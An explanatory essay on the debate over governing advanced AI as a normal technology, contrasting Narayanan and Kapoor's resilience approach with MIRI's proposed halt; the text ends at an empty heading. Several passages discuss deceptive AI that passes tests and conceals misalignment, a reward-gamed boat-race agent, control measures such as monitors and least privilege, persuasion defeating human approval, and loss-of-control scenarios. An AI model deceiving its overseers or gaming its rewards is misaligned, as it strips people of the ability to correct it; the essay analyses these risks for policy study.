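# Treating advanced AI as a normal technology: the risk that governments neglect, overregulate or misjudge it

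## What does it mean to treat AI as a normal technology, and what is the worry?

To treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a normal technology is to govern it much like electricity, cars and the internet. Legislatures and agencies write rules on product safety, liability and consumer protection, license particular trades, and revise all of this as the technology spreads. Researchers and officials disagree about whether that is enough for advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is not, and argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. In the book's online supplement, they warn that officials may fail to understand the problem and "treat AI as a normal technology that should not be strangled by overregulation".

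Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, assembled the supplement, which answers common questions chapter by chapter. MIRI's *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* answers that it depends on how, and how soon, they act. It says that as of August 2025 no government had mounted anything close to a serious response. Near the end, it also warns that officials who do take an interest may misread what they are dealing with.

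Yudkowsky and Soares expect officials to regulate too little because they fear regulating too much, though out of context the quotation can read as a complaint about red tape. The remedy they favour goes far beyond ordinary rules. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sketches how major governments could stop anyone from building superintelligence. A related proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and asks how governments should respond even if the danger is "only" that large.

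Other people worry that alarm will push governments to do too much or to focus on the wrong problems. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that talk of rogue superintelligent machines misdirects public concern and derails law and policy, and that utopian promises do the same. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's legal summary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.

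The normal technology view is that even very powerful AI will spread over decades and stay under human control, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The distinct-response view is that ordinary regulation is not enough, because advanced AI could cause a sudden or irreversible catastrophe.

### The basic concepts

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and most current models learn how to do this from data. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, called its parameters or weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

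Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Researchers and smaller firms benefit a good deal from such models. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and can run it where nobody is monitoring. The release date therefore matters a great deal to regulators, because a later rule has little effect on copies already on private machines.

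Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the concept as usually conceived. They think what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have always gained it by using tools, of which AI is one.

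In the United States, "superintelligence" now also has an official meaning that has little to do with the technical one. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence"; Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the text. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set, and so would seem to include spam filters. It also gives the science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. TPM's opinion piece *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* argues that the relabelling weakens the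 word as a warning, because safety advocates had used it for a future threshold and the government now applies it to products already on sale.

Alignment is the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with human values and expectations. A misaligned system acts against the intent of its developer or user without anyone wanting it to, so misalignment is different from misuse by a person with bad intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle one spot forever, hitting the same targets for points, because its scoring rule did not capture what its designers wanted. Proponents of the distinct-response view worry about the same gap between what is rewarded and what is intended in a system capable enough to resist correction.

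Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, so that each advance helps produce the next. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish it from invention, which is developing new AI methods, and from innovation, which is developing products that use them. Diffusion can be slow even when invention is fast, because organizations such as hospitals and factories must change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric power. People who expect recursive self-improvement to matter most tend to expect abrupt change, while those who expect diffusion to determine the speed of change think there will be time to adapt.

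The time available determines which kind of rule can work. Lawyers call rules that act before harm *ex ante* and rules that act after it *ex post*. A regulator that reviews a medical device before sale acts ex ante, and a court that awards damages to an injured patient acts ex post, although the prospect of paying damages also makes manufacturers more careful beforehand. Governments often learn from an accident and then write rules to prevent the next one. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices swing too far. This approach works only if society survives the first accident in good enough shape to learn from it.

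It is not unusual for governments to act before harm occurs, as they do when they review medical devices. In this debate, a measure counts as extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens those who did not cause it, or bypasses the normal process of government. The distinction is blurred, since device review also restricts sellers in advance, but that review is based on long experience of what faulty devices do to patients. There is no comparable experience with the gravest AI risks. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

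### Three senses of "normal"

Narayanan and Kapoor mean three things by "AI is normal technology." They describe today's AI as a tool that people control. They predict that this will remain true for the foreseeable future, with large economic effects arriving over decades. They also argue that governments should treat AI as a tool, and that keeping control of it does not require drastic intervention.

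A person can accept one of these and reject another, as some of the best-known participants do. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month as the essay, describes AI automating AI research and advancing rapidly to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write it, later wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025) with Narayanan and Kapoor. All five agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. The three *AI 2027* writers therefore accepted the description but rejected the forecast. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not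 expect it anytime soon, and conceded that its arrival within a decade would mean their framework had failed or stopped being useful.

Even the description of AI as a normal technology needs rechecking as the technology changes. The same article said that AI systems would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By September 2026, a system of thousands of OpenAI agents had produced a formal proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, as Rafizadeh recounts. Whether a proof counts as independent scientific discovery is debatable, but it is closer than either camp seemed to expect so soon. Even if the prediction about science was wrong, the normal-technology forecast could still hold, because it concerns AI's effects on society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses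 to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation.

The prescription does not follow automatically from the forecast. Someone might think gradual diffusion is by far the most likely outcome and still want strong precautions against the small chance of a catastrophe, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. Someone else might expect dangerous superintelligence yet favour ordinary rules, because they think any emergency measure a government is likely to adopt would do no good. When an official calls AI a normal technology, it is worth asking which of the three claims they mean, because evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

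None of the three implies that AI is trivial. Electricity and the internet are normal technologies in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and both remade daily life. Because the word "normal" had caused confusion, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they did not mean "nothing to see here", and that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". They stressed how badly people predict the social effects of powerful technologies. The harms of AI companions had surprised most observers, they noted, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. In their view, this makes AI a more serious challenge for policymakers, who have to react to effects that nobody foresaw.

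A normal technology can still be heavily regulated, as cars, aircraft and medical devices are. The supplement's sentence joins two ideas, that AI is a normal technology and that regulation would strangle it. An official could hold both, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that governments "can and must" regulate consequential new uses of AI as they arise. The attitude MIRI fears is therefore narrower than the normal technology view as its main proponents state it.

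### Four ways to go wrong

A government can neglect a grave danger by, for example, leaving safety testing to voluntary company promises. A model that helps a novice build a biological weapon might then reach the public before any outsider has examined it. The supplement's sentence describes this error, and parts of the example are already real. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices such help, and Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary.

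A government can also aim ordinary regulation at the wrong target. A law might class every use of AI in insurance as high-risk, so that software for reading scanned forms requires the same paperwork as software that rejects claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say such categories may be a mistake because risk may vary more among the tasks within one field than between fields. Someone who expects the danger to arise inside a laboratory, before any product exists, would object instead that the law does not cover laboratories.

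A government might also impose extraordinary measures on a technology that does not need them. For example, it might ban open-weight models to prevent a machine takeover that was never going to happen, and so leave the market to a few large firms. Narayanan and Kapoor add that outside researchers would lose the deep access that safety work requires, and that a flaw in one dominant model would affect every product that relies on it. Partly for these reasons, they oppose nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

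Finally, the danger may be real, but the extraordinary measure may fail to stop it. A government might require a licence to train frontier models, see every honest company comply, and then discover that a hostile group had trained one without applying. The public would live with the restriction and still suffer the catastrophe, perhaps with weaker defences because officials had relied on the licence. Supporters of such measures have reason to take this error as seriously as critics do. MIRI has drafted a treaty that combines many mechanisms, all of which it believes would be necessary.

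In defining the evidence dilemma, Bengio and colleagues put "ineffective or unnecessary regulations" together on one side, but the two call for different remedies. A government should repeal an unnecessary regulation but strengthen or replace one that fails against a real threat, and the two can be hard to tell apart. If a government bans open-weight models and no catastrophe follows, the ban may have worked or the danger may never have existed.

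A government that guards harder against neglect usually accepts more risk of needless restriction, and vice versa. Poorly targeted rules and weak enforcement are largely design faults, which officials can reduce without first settling whether AI is a normal technology. A government can also make several of these errors at once, for instance by burdening insurers with paperwork while no one outside the AI companies examines the most capable models.

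## Why do some researchers think ordinary regulation is enough?

Some researchers think ordinary regulation is enough because they expect there to be time to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI methods might improve suddenly, but argue that a better model changes little until someone builds a product around it, people adopt the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Regulators, managers and customers can intervene at each step. In their later guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between what AI can do and how it affects society, and say that anyone who accepts this picture has accepted their thesis.

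In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the outcome they consider the median but attach no probabilities to it, so the essay gives governments no estimate of how likely the worst outcomes are. They leave out military AI, which involves secret capabilities and would need its own analysis. They also describe a world with much more advanced AI without trying to predict what comes after it, because they think people at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have predicted electricity.

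### From the laboratory to daily life

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) used software engineering to show how the stages differ. First, models get better at writing code. Companies then turn the models into coding agents, products that programmers can use. Programmers experiment loosely at first and later learn which practices produce dependable software. In the last stage, adaptation, whole industries reorganise. For example, firms might stop buying software and write their own. Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

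Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A major reason, they argue, is that testers struggle to foresee how a complex model will behave in use. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the tests in effect gave the model the answer. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators of medical devices add further checks. The list covers only one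 kind of decision, though, so it is weak evidence about fields where errors do little harm and adoption can go much faster.

Building the product can also take a long time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. This took more than two decades because the cars could not safely learn from millions of crashes. Many organisations also depend on unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put little weight on exam results. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests memorised law more than the judgement that goes into a legal filing.

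Then organisations have to change. Early factories had one large steam engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners gained little when they replaced the steam engine with electric power. The gains came about 40 years later, after they had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan sees something similar in office work. He told Persuasion in a 2026 interview that AI already writes most code, yet the number of software engineers is still growing. He divides such work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering a result for which somebody is accountable, and he thinks AI has mainly shortened the second part. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, replied that companies built around AI from the start might organise themselves quite differently. This is a serious objection, because a firm that never had to reorganise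 could avoid much of the delay that the argument relies on.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their conclusion would hold even with very rapid progress in AI methods, including self-improving AI. In their guide, they say that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. For example, a better design does not give a model permission to treat patients or move money. They expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment at which recursive self-improvement begins. In his keynote, however, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

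Early evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is mixed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI assistance caused most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that agents working alone achieved at most 15% of the gains from a training method that people had devised. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research without waiting for a customer, a licence or a sector regulator, so the usual sources of delay give the least protection there.

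### Keeping control of capable systems

If very capable AI systems do arrive, some people fear losing control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor break this fear into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and powerful systems then act against human interests. People who expect superintelligence generally doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they focus on alignment, hoping that a powerful system will at least have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in aligning an arbitrarily powerful system and much more in preventing systems from gaining such power. For example, an accountant may know how to empty a company's bank account but be unable to do it because the bank requires a second signature.

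These researchers are confident partly because they do not expect AI to be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. Chess is an exception, because fast calculation matters so much there that a human partner adds almost nothing to the machine. They argue that few real tasks are like chess, and that where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and leave people in charge of the whole. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and a failure of either prediction could prove them wrong. The prediction about persuasion matters more for safety, because requiring a second person's approval offers no protection if an AI system can persuade that person to give it.

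To keep AI under control, Narayanan and Kapoor favour methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Auditors can test a system before release and periodically afterwards, and monitoring can alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly. The security principle of "least privilege" gives each user or program only the access its task requires, so a customer-service agent might see one customer's order but not the whole database. Designers can make actions reversible, add automatic cut-offs, and have simpler, more reliable AI systems watch over more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reject requiring a person to approve every action, because they think the reviewer would soon approve everything without checking, or a less careful competitor would win the market. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI through methods like these, much as factory workers went from manual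 labour to running and monitoring machines.

Companies would still need a reason to keep AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poorly controlled AI will often make too many errors to be profitable, and that safety rules should cover the cases where it would still make money. In meatpacking, mining and steamboats, firms cut corners on safety because others bore the cost, until regulation made the firms pay. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety contributed to Waymo's success, though a handful of companies is thin evidence for a general rule.

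Social media went much worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. It is usually clear whose car crashed, but it is very hard to say how much a recommendation algorithm contributed to a teenager's depression, so social media companies suffer little damage to their reputations. Narayanan told Persuasion that research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with social media. He and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Ordinary regulation has a good record with the transport kind, but its defenders are mostly hoping that governments will handle the other kind better than they handled social media.

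### Misalignment and misuse

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system the opportunity. Organisations try out a new system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot broke traffic laws or stole in order to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

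A deceptive system is harder to deal with, because it might behave well during testing and cause harm once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and they regard it as an important engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and rely on defences outside the model, such as secure infrastructure and financial controls. This is one of the weaker steps in their argument, because trial runs on minor tasks are a good way to catch a clumsy system, but a system that can tell when it is being tested will pass them. Nearly all of the protection then has to come from inspection and outside defences, so their argument depends on how good those are at the time.

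Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the uncertainty comes from gaps in our knowledge. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already settled, and the 2% reflected gaps in their measurements, which later observations filled. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment may be similar, so the true risk could be zero and research could show this. This is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, since an asteroid on course to hit the Earth would also have looked speculative until somebody measured its path properly.

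Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model's refusals are an unreliable defence against misuse, because the model often lacks the context to know what is harmful. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or from a criminal who wants an employee's password. In *The newsletter at a glance*, they date this argument to a March 2024 essay and compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They accept that training models to refuse deters casual offenders, but they would put the main defences at the later stages an attack has to pass through. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training would protect against fraud, and screening orders for dangerous materials would protect against biological weapons.

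### Why they favour resilience

Their policy conclusions draw on *Resilience* (Marchant and Stevens, 2017), a law review article on governing new technologies such as synthetic biology and AI. The article compares four approaches and gives an example of where each might be the main one.

| Approach | What it does | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Estimates a risk from data before harm occurs, then reduces it to an acceptable level | A new chemical | New technologies often lack the data |
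| Precaution | Holds a technology back until someone has shown that it is safe | Altering a flu virus to make it more contagious | Society loses the benefits while it waits |
| Liability | Makes those responsible pay after harm occurs | A self-driving car accident | Victims may be unable to prove the cause, or the firm may be bankrupt |
| Resilience | Prepares in advance to limit damage and recover from it | AI | Some harms leave no chance of recovery |

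Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly, because the risks are hard to identify before a system is in use. They think liability works better, although courts may struggle to establish what caused an injury, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products. They therefore favor resilience, which they define as reducing both the chance that a shock causes harm and the severity of any harm. A shock might be the theft of a model's weights or a sudden jump in what attackers can do.

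Marchant and Stevens assigned AI to resilience in 2017 because they considered the risks of superintelligence "diffuse and distant". In the same article they say that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible, which is why they put the altered flu virus under precaution. Someone who accepts their framework but thinks superintelligence is close could reasonably put AI in the same category as the virus. The choice of resilience therefore depends on the forecast that superintelligence is distant, and is not independent evidence for that forecast.

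Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups, and they hope people with very different views of AI can agree on three of them. The first protects the foundations of society, such as a free press and fair labour markets, against shocks of any kind. The second builds the capacity that good policy needs, through research funding, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, and more technical experts in government. The third consists of direct defences that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

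The remaining measures, which are the contentious ones, promote competition, open-weight models, wide access to AI for defenders, and a variety of regulators instead of a single powerful one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and staying ready to change course. Changing course is fairly easy with some of the measures, since a legislature can merge two regulators, but much harder with open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies.

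Narayanan and Kapoor still support regulating AI, and they argue that good rules can help a technology spread. The United States gave electronic signatures legal force in 2000, which helped people trust online commerce, and the number of registered drones rose rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016.

### Why they reject nonproliferation

Export controls on chips, licences for building powerful models and bans on open-weight models are all forms of nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments could not enforce such policies for long. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and some publish their code, data and methods. Rich states can easily afford to train models, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling, so a government that began by monitoring a few large data centres would have to monitor more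 and more of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also consider it brittle to rely on keeping models out of the wrong hands. A single leak or a cheaper training method can defeat that approach, and a government that relied on secrecy may have few other protections in place. They compare the danger of relying on one dominant model to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They add that central control can itself make AI more dangerous. A developer who wants a model to judge whether a user has bad intentions may give it access to the user's search history and other private data. Enough decisions like this would give AI systems the kind of power that people on all sides of the debate worry about.

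The point about enforcement is stronger for old capabilities than for new ones. Leading systems are still so expensive to develop from scratch that few groups can build one when it first becomes possible. Restrictions might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability even if they cannot prevent it. The value of a delay depends on how governments use it, a problem Kapoor and Narayanan took up a year later.

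### When is an intervention extraordinary?

In May 2026 they published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, again with the Knight First Amendment Institute, in reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them that AI was changing the labour market slowly. Unemployment in the United States was below 5%, and even occupations that seemed easy to automate were adding jobs. But he thought AI differed from earlier technologies in developing dangerous abilities that its makers had not foreseen, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling some of their products.

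Kapoor and Narayanan responded by separating two arguments that readers had run together. Slow diffusion explains why AI will not suddenly put everyone out of work, but not why it would be safe from misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital may need years to adopt a new model, while a criminal can use the same model to attack the hospital's network on the day it comes out. They wrote that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared. The original essay did treat misuse separately, so this is partly a clarification. It still means that the best-supported part of their case, the history of electricity and other technologies that spread slowly, has little bearing on the dangers that most worry Thompson.

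The three marks of an extraordinary intervention also come from the essay: it acts before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who did not cause it, and bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration. Kapoor and Narayanan treat these as a matter of degree, so the more marks an intervention has, the better the case for it must be. Precaution may be right, they say, but it needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive remedy is available. A ban on releasing a model also burdens the company that built it and its law-abiding users, though someone else is the wrongdoer. By this standard, Kapoor and Narayanan rate several real policies as fairly mild. They say voluntary government testing of models before release could give defenders valuable time, and they call export controls on chips a modest step on which reasonable people can disagree. But they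 object to restrictions on open-weight models and to licensing regimes that would give officials continuing authority over which models companies may release.

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for such controls. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that those controls have required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. Enforcement was still possible because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are public knowledge and they estimate that rival states can match the best models within months. A supporter of controls would answer that advanced chips are the equivalent. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that chip controls may preserve a country's lead but do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because companies sell access to their best models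 and open-weight models follow a few months behind.

This is also why they fear escalating state power. If restrictions keep failing, a government determined to make them work must extend them from chips to open-weight models, then to paid access, and eventually to what researchers may publish. They saw a warning sign in the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Other powerful digital technologies will follow AI, so powers a government takes for this emergency could well become permanent.

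These researchers' historical examples give mixed support to the fear that extraordinary measures will escalate. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. By the time it passed, it covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also eventually dropped its restrictions on encryption software. In both cases the normal process corrected an overreaction, which suggests that escalation is far from inevitable. The example of dynamite supports the fear better, since terrorism with dynamite helped bring about a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance. The researchers ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop, which seems fair whichever example is the better guide.

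### Who will build the resilience?

The alternative that Kapoor and Narayanan propose has worked before, at least in computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and improved the way they distributed fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs, have long been better than people at finding flaws. Attackers could download them too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines.

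They now want the same kind of effort for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, with AI-assisted testing of their defences and rewards for people who find flaws. Against biological attacks, they propose better screening of synthetic biology orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trials in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds using AI, so that officials can find the gaps. The record in computer security is encouraging, but it may not carry over to biology. A company can usually repair its software and recover after an attack, whereas a single successful release of a pathogen could kill many people before anyone could learn from it.

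A more basic difficulty is that governments have done little of this work, a record that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call "underwhelming". Both sides of the debate support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but as of May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan could find no concrete federal action on any of these. They blame the American system of government, in which too many people can block a decision and each decision requires too much procedure. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local bodies to act on what they hear. By contrast, the president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act, and voters may enjoy seeing the companies bear the burden.

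This weakens the comparison between the two policies. Kapoor and Narayanan judge nonproliferation by how it would work in practice, with leaks, evasion and overreach, whereas much of the appeal of resilience depends on governments becoming better at governing. Marchant and Stevens argued that strong resilience measures reduce the need for precaution, but this is a reason to do without precaution only if the measures exist.

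Kapoor and Narayanan reply that resilience helps even when it is incomplete, because a hospital that has secured its network is safer even if the next one has not, while a restriction on models may fail everywhere at once. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience will end up having to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. They accept that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run, so they are closer to their opponents on temporary limits than the argument over "extraordinary" intervention suggests. The two sides disagree mainly about permanent controls and about whether anyone would use the months that a temporary limit provides.

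### The position in November 2026

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues, who hold the normal technology view, announced a nonprofit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They called advanced AI a transformative technology and said that adapting to it would require dramatic institutional change. They want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part, and they describe resilience as the most neglected part.

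Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. The first believes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle in society. This group, they note, includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down because they too think capability decides everything. The second group treats existing professions, rules and organisations as fixed and tries to make AI fit them. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the second group that institutions limit the effects of AI and that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to defending the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In medicine, an enthusiast may say that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years. The researchers think it is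 more useful to ask how regulators could make drug testing faster without making it less safe.

Recursive self-improvement has also become more prominent in their work. In April 2025 they gave it a short passage in a discussion of the limits to progress in AI methods. It is now the first item on the new organisation's research agenda, with regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. They doubt that agents are close to doing such research, partly because human experts rejected both papers that agents wrote for *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026). But they want early warning in case they are wrong.

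The claim that ordinary regulation is enough now means that governments can manage AI through the normal democratic process if they greatly improve that process. It no longer means, if it ever did, that today's rules and agencies are sufficient. The need for improvement creates some tension within the argument. Institutions change slowly, which gives society time to adjust to AI in the workplace, but they are just as slow to build defences. A hospital that needs ten years to reorganise its work around AI may also need several years to secure its network, leaving it exposed to attack in the meantime.

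## Why do others think advanced AI needs a distinct response?

The normal technology view assumes that society will have time to build its defences and will survive its early mistakes. People who want a distinct response doubt one or the other. Some think the worst mistake would be permanent, and some think AI will soon improve faster than legislatures and agencies can act. Others point out that even developers cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. Writers often conflate these arguments, but a person can accept any one of them without the rest, and they justify different policies.

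### Irreversibility

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that regulators could not learn from accidents with superintelligence as they do from plane crashes. However long researchers study weaker systems and correct what goes wrong, they must eventually rely on the same methods to control a system that could overpower them, and they cannot safely test that beforehand. If the methods fail then, nobody will survive to improve the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair after launch.

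In a July 2026 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, argued that developers cannot rely on noticing AI's problems early and fixing them one by one, because some failures stay hidden (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). A capable system that knows it is misaligned may conceal this until it no longer needs to, so developers lack the quick, reliable feedback that helps engineers improve an engine. Kokotajlo also thinks AI is more dangerous to its owners than nuclear weapons are. A country's own warheads are extremely unlikely to go off by accident, but he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions.

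Yudkowsky and Soares believe that any developer using present methods would fail, so better safety standards would not satisfy them and they want governments to stop everyone at once. In their book, they propose international monitoring of advanced chips, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and a ban on publishing research that makes powerful AI cheaper to build. If a country refused to comply, they would have governments use force against a data centre.

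*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by MIRI, sets out in legal text a phased halt that could postpone superintelligence for decades. Its drafters acknowledge that the world would give up some beneficial uses of AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the agreement would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also expect it to work less well as AI advances. If they are right about that, a government that waits for clearer evidence may find that the halt it finally wants is no longer enforceable.

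The best reply to these arguments is that a government which knows a failure would be permanent knows how bad it would be, but not how likely it is or whether a halt would prevent it. Many imaginable disasters would be permanent, and no government can stop an industry for each of them. A halt lasting decades would also do some permanent harm, for example to patients who died waiting for a treatment that AI might have helped to find. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that organisations hand over power gradually, so smaller failures should come first and people could learn from them.

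MIRI reports a more hopeful answer from Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that the higher it is, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. To rally, people must recognise a warning in time. A failure that the system conceals would give them none, and small failures are useful warnings of a large failure only if they resemble it.

The remaining argument is still a good reason not to adopt a general policy of waiting for an accident. Anyone who thinks a loss of control is likely has a strong reason to want a halt. For someone who thinks it unlikely, the same reasoning supports less drastic precautions, such as testing a system before its developer relies on it and making sure that people can still shut it down. The argument also applies to a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help, which would be just as hard to reverse and could happen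 without a loss of control.

### Speed

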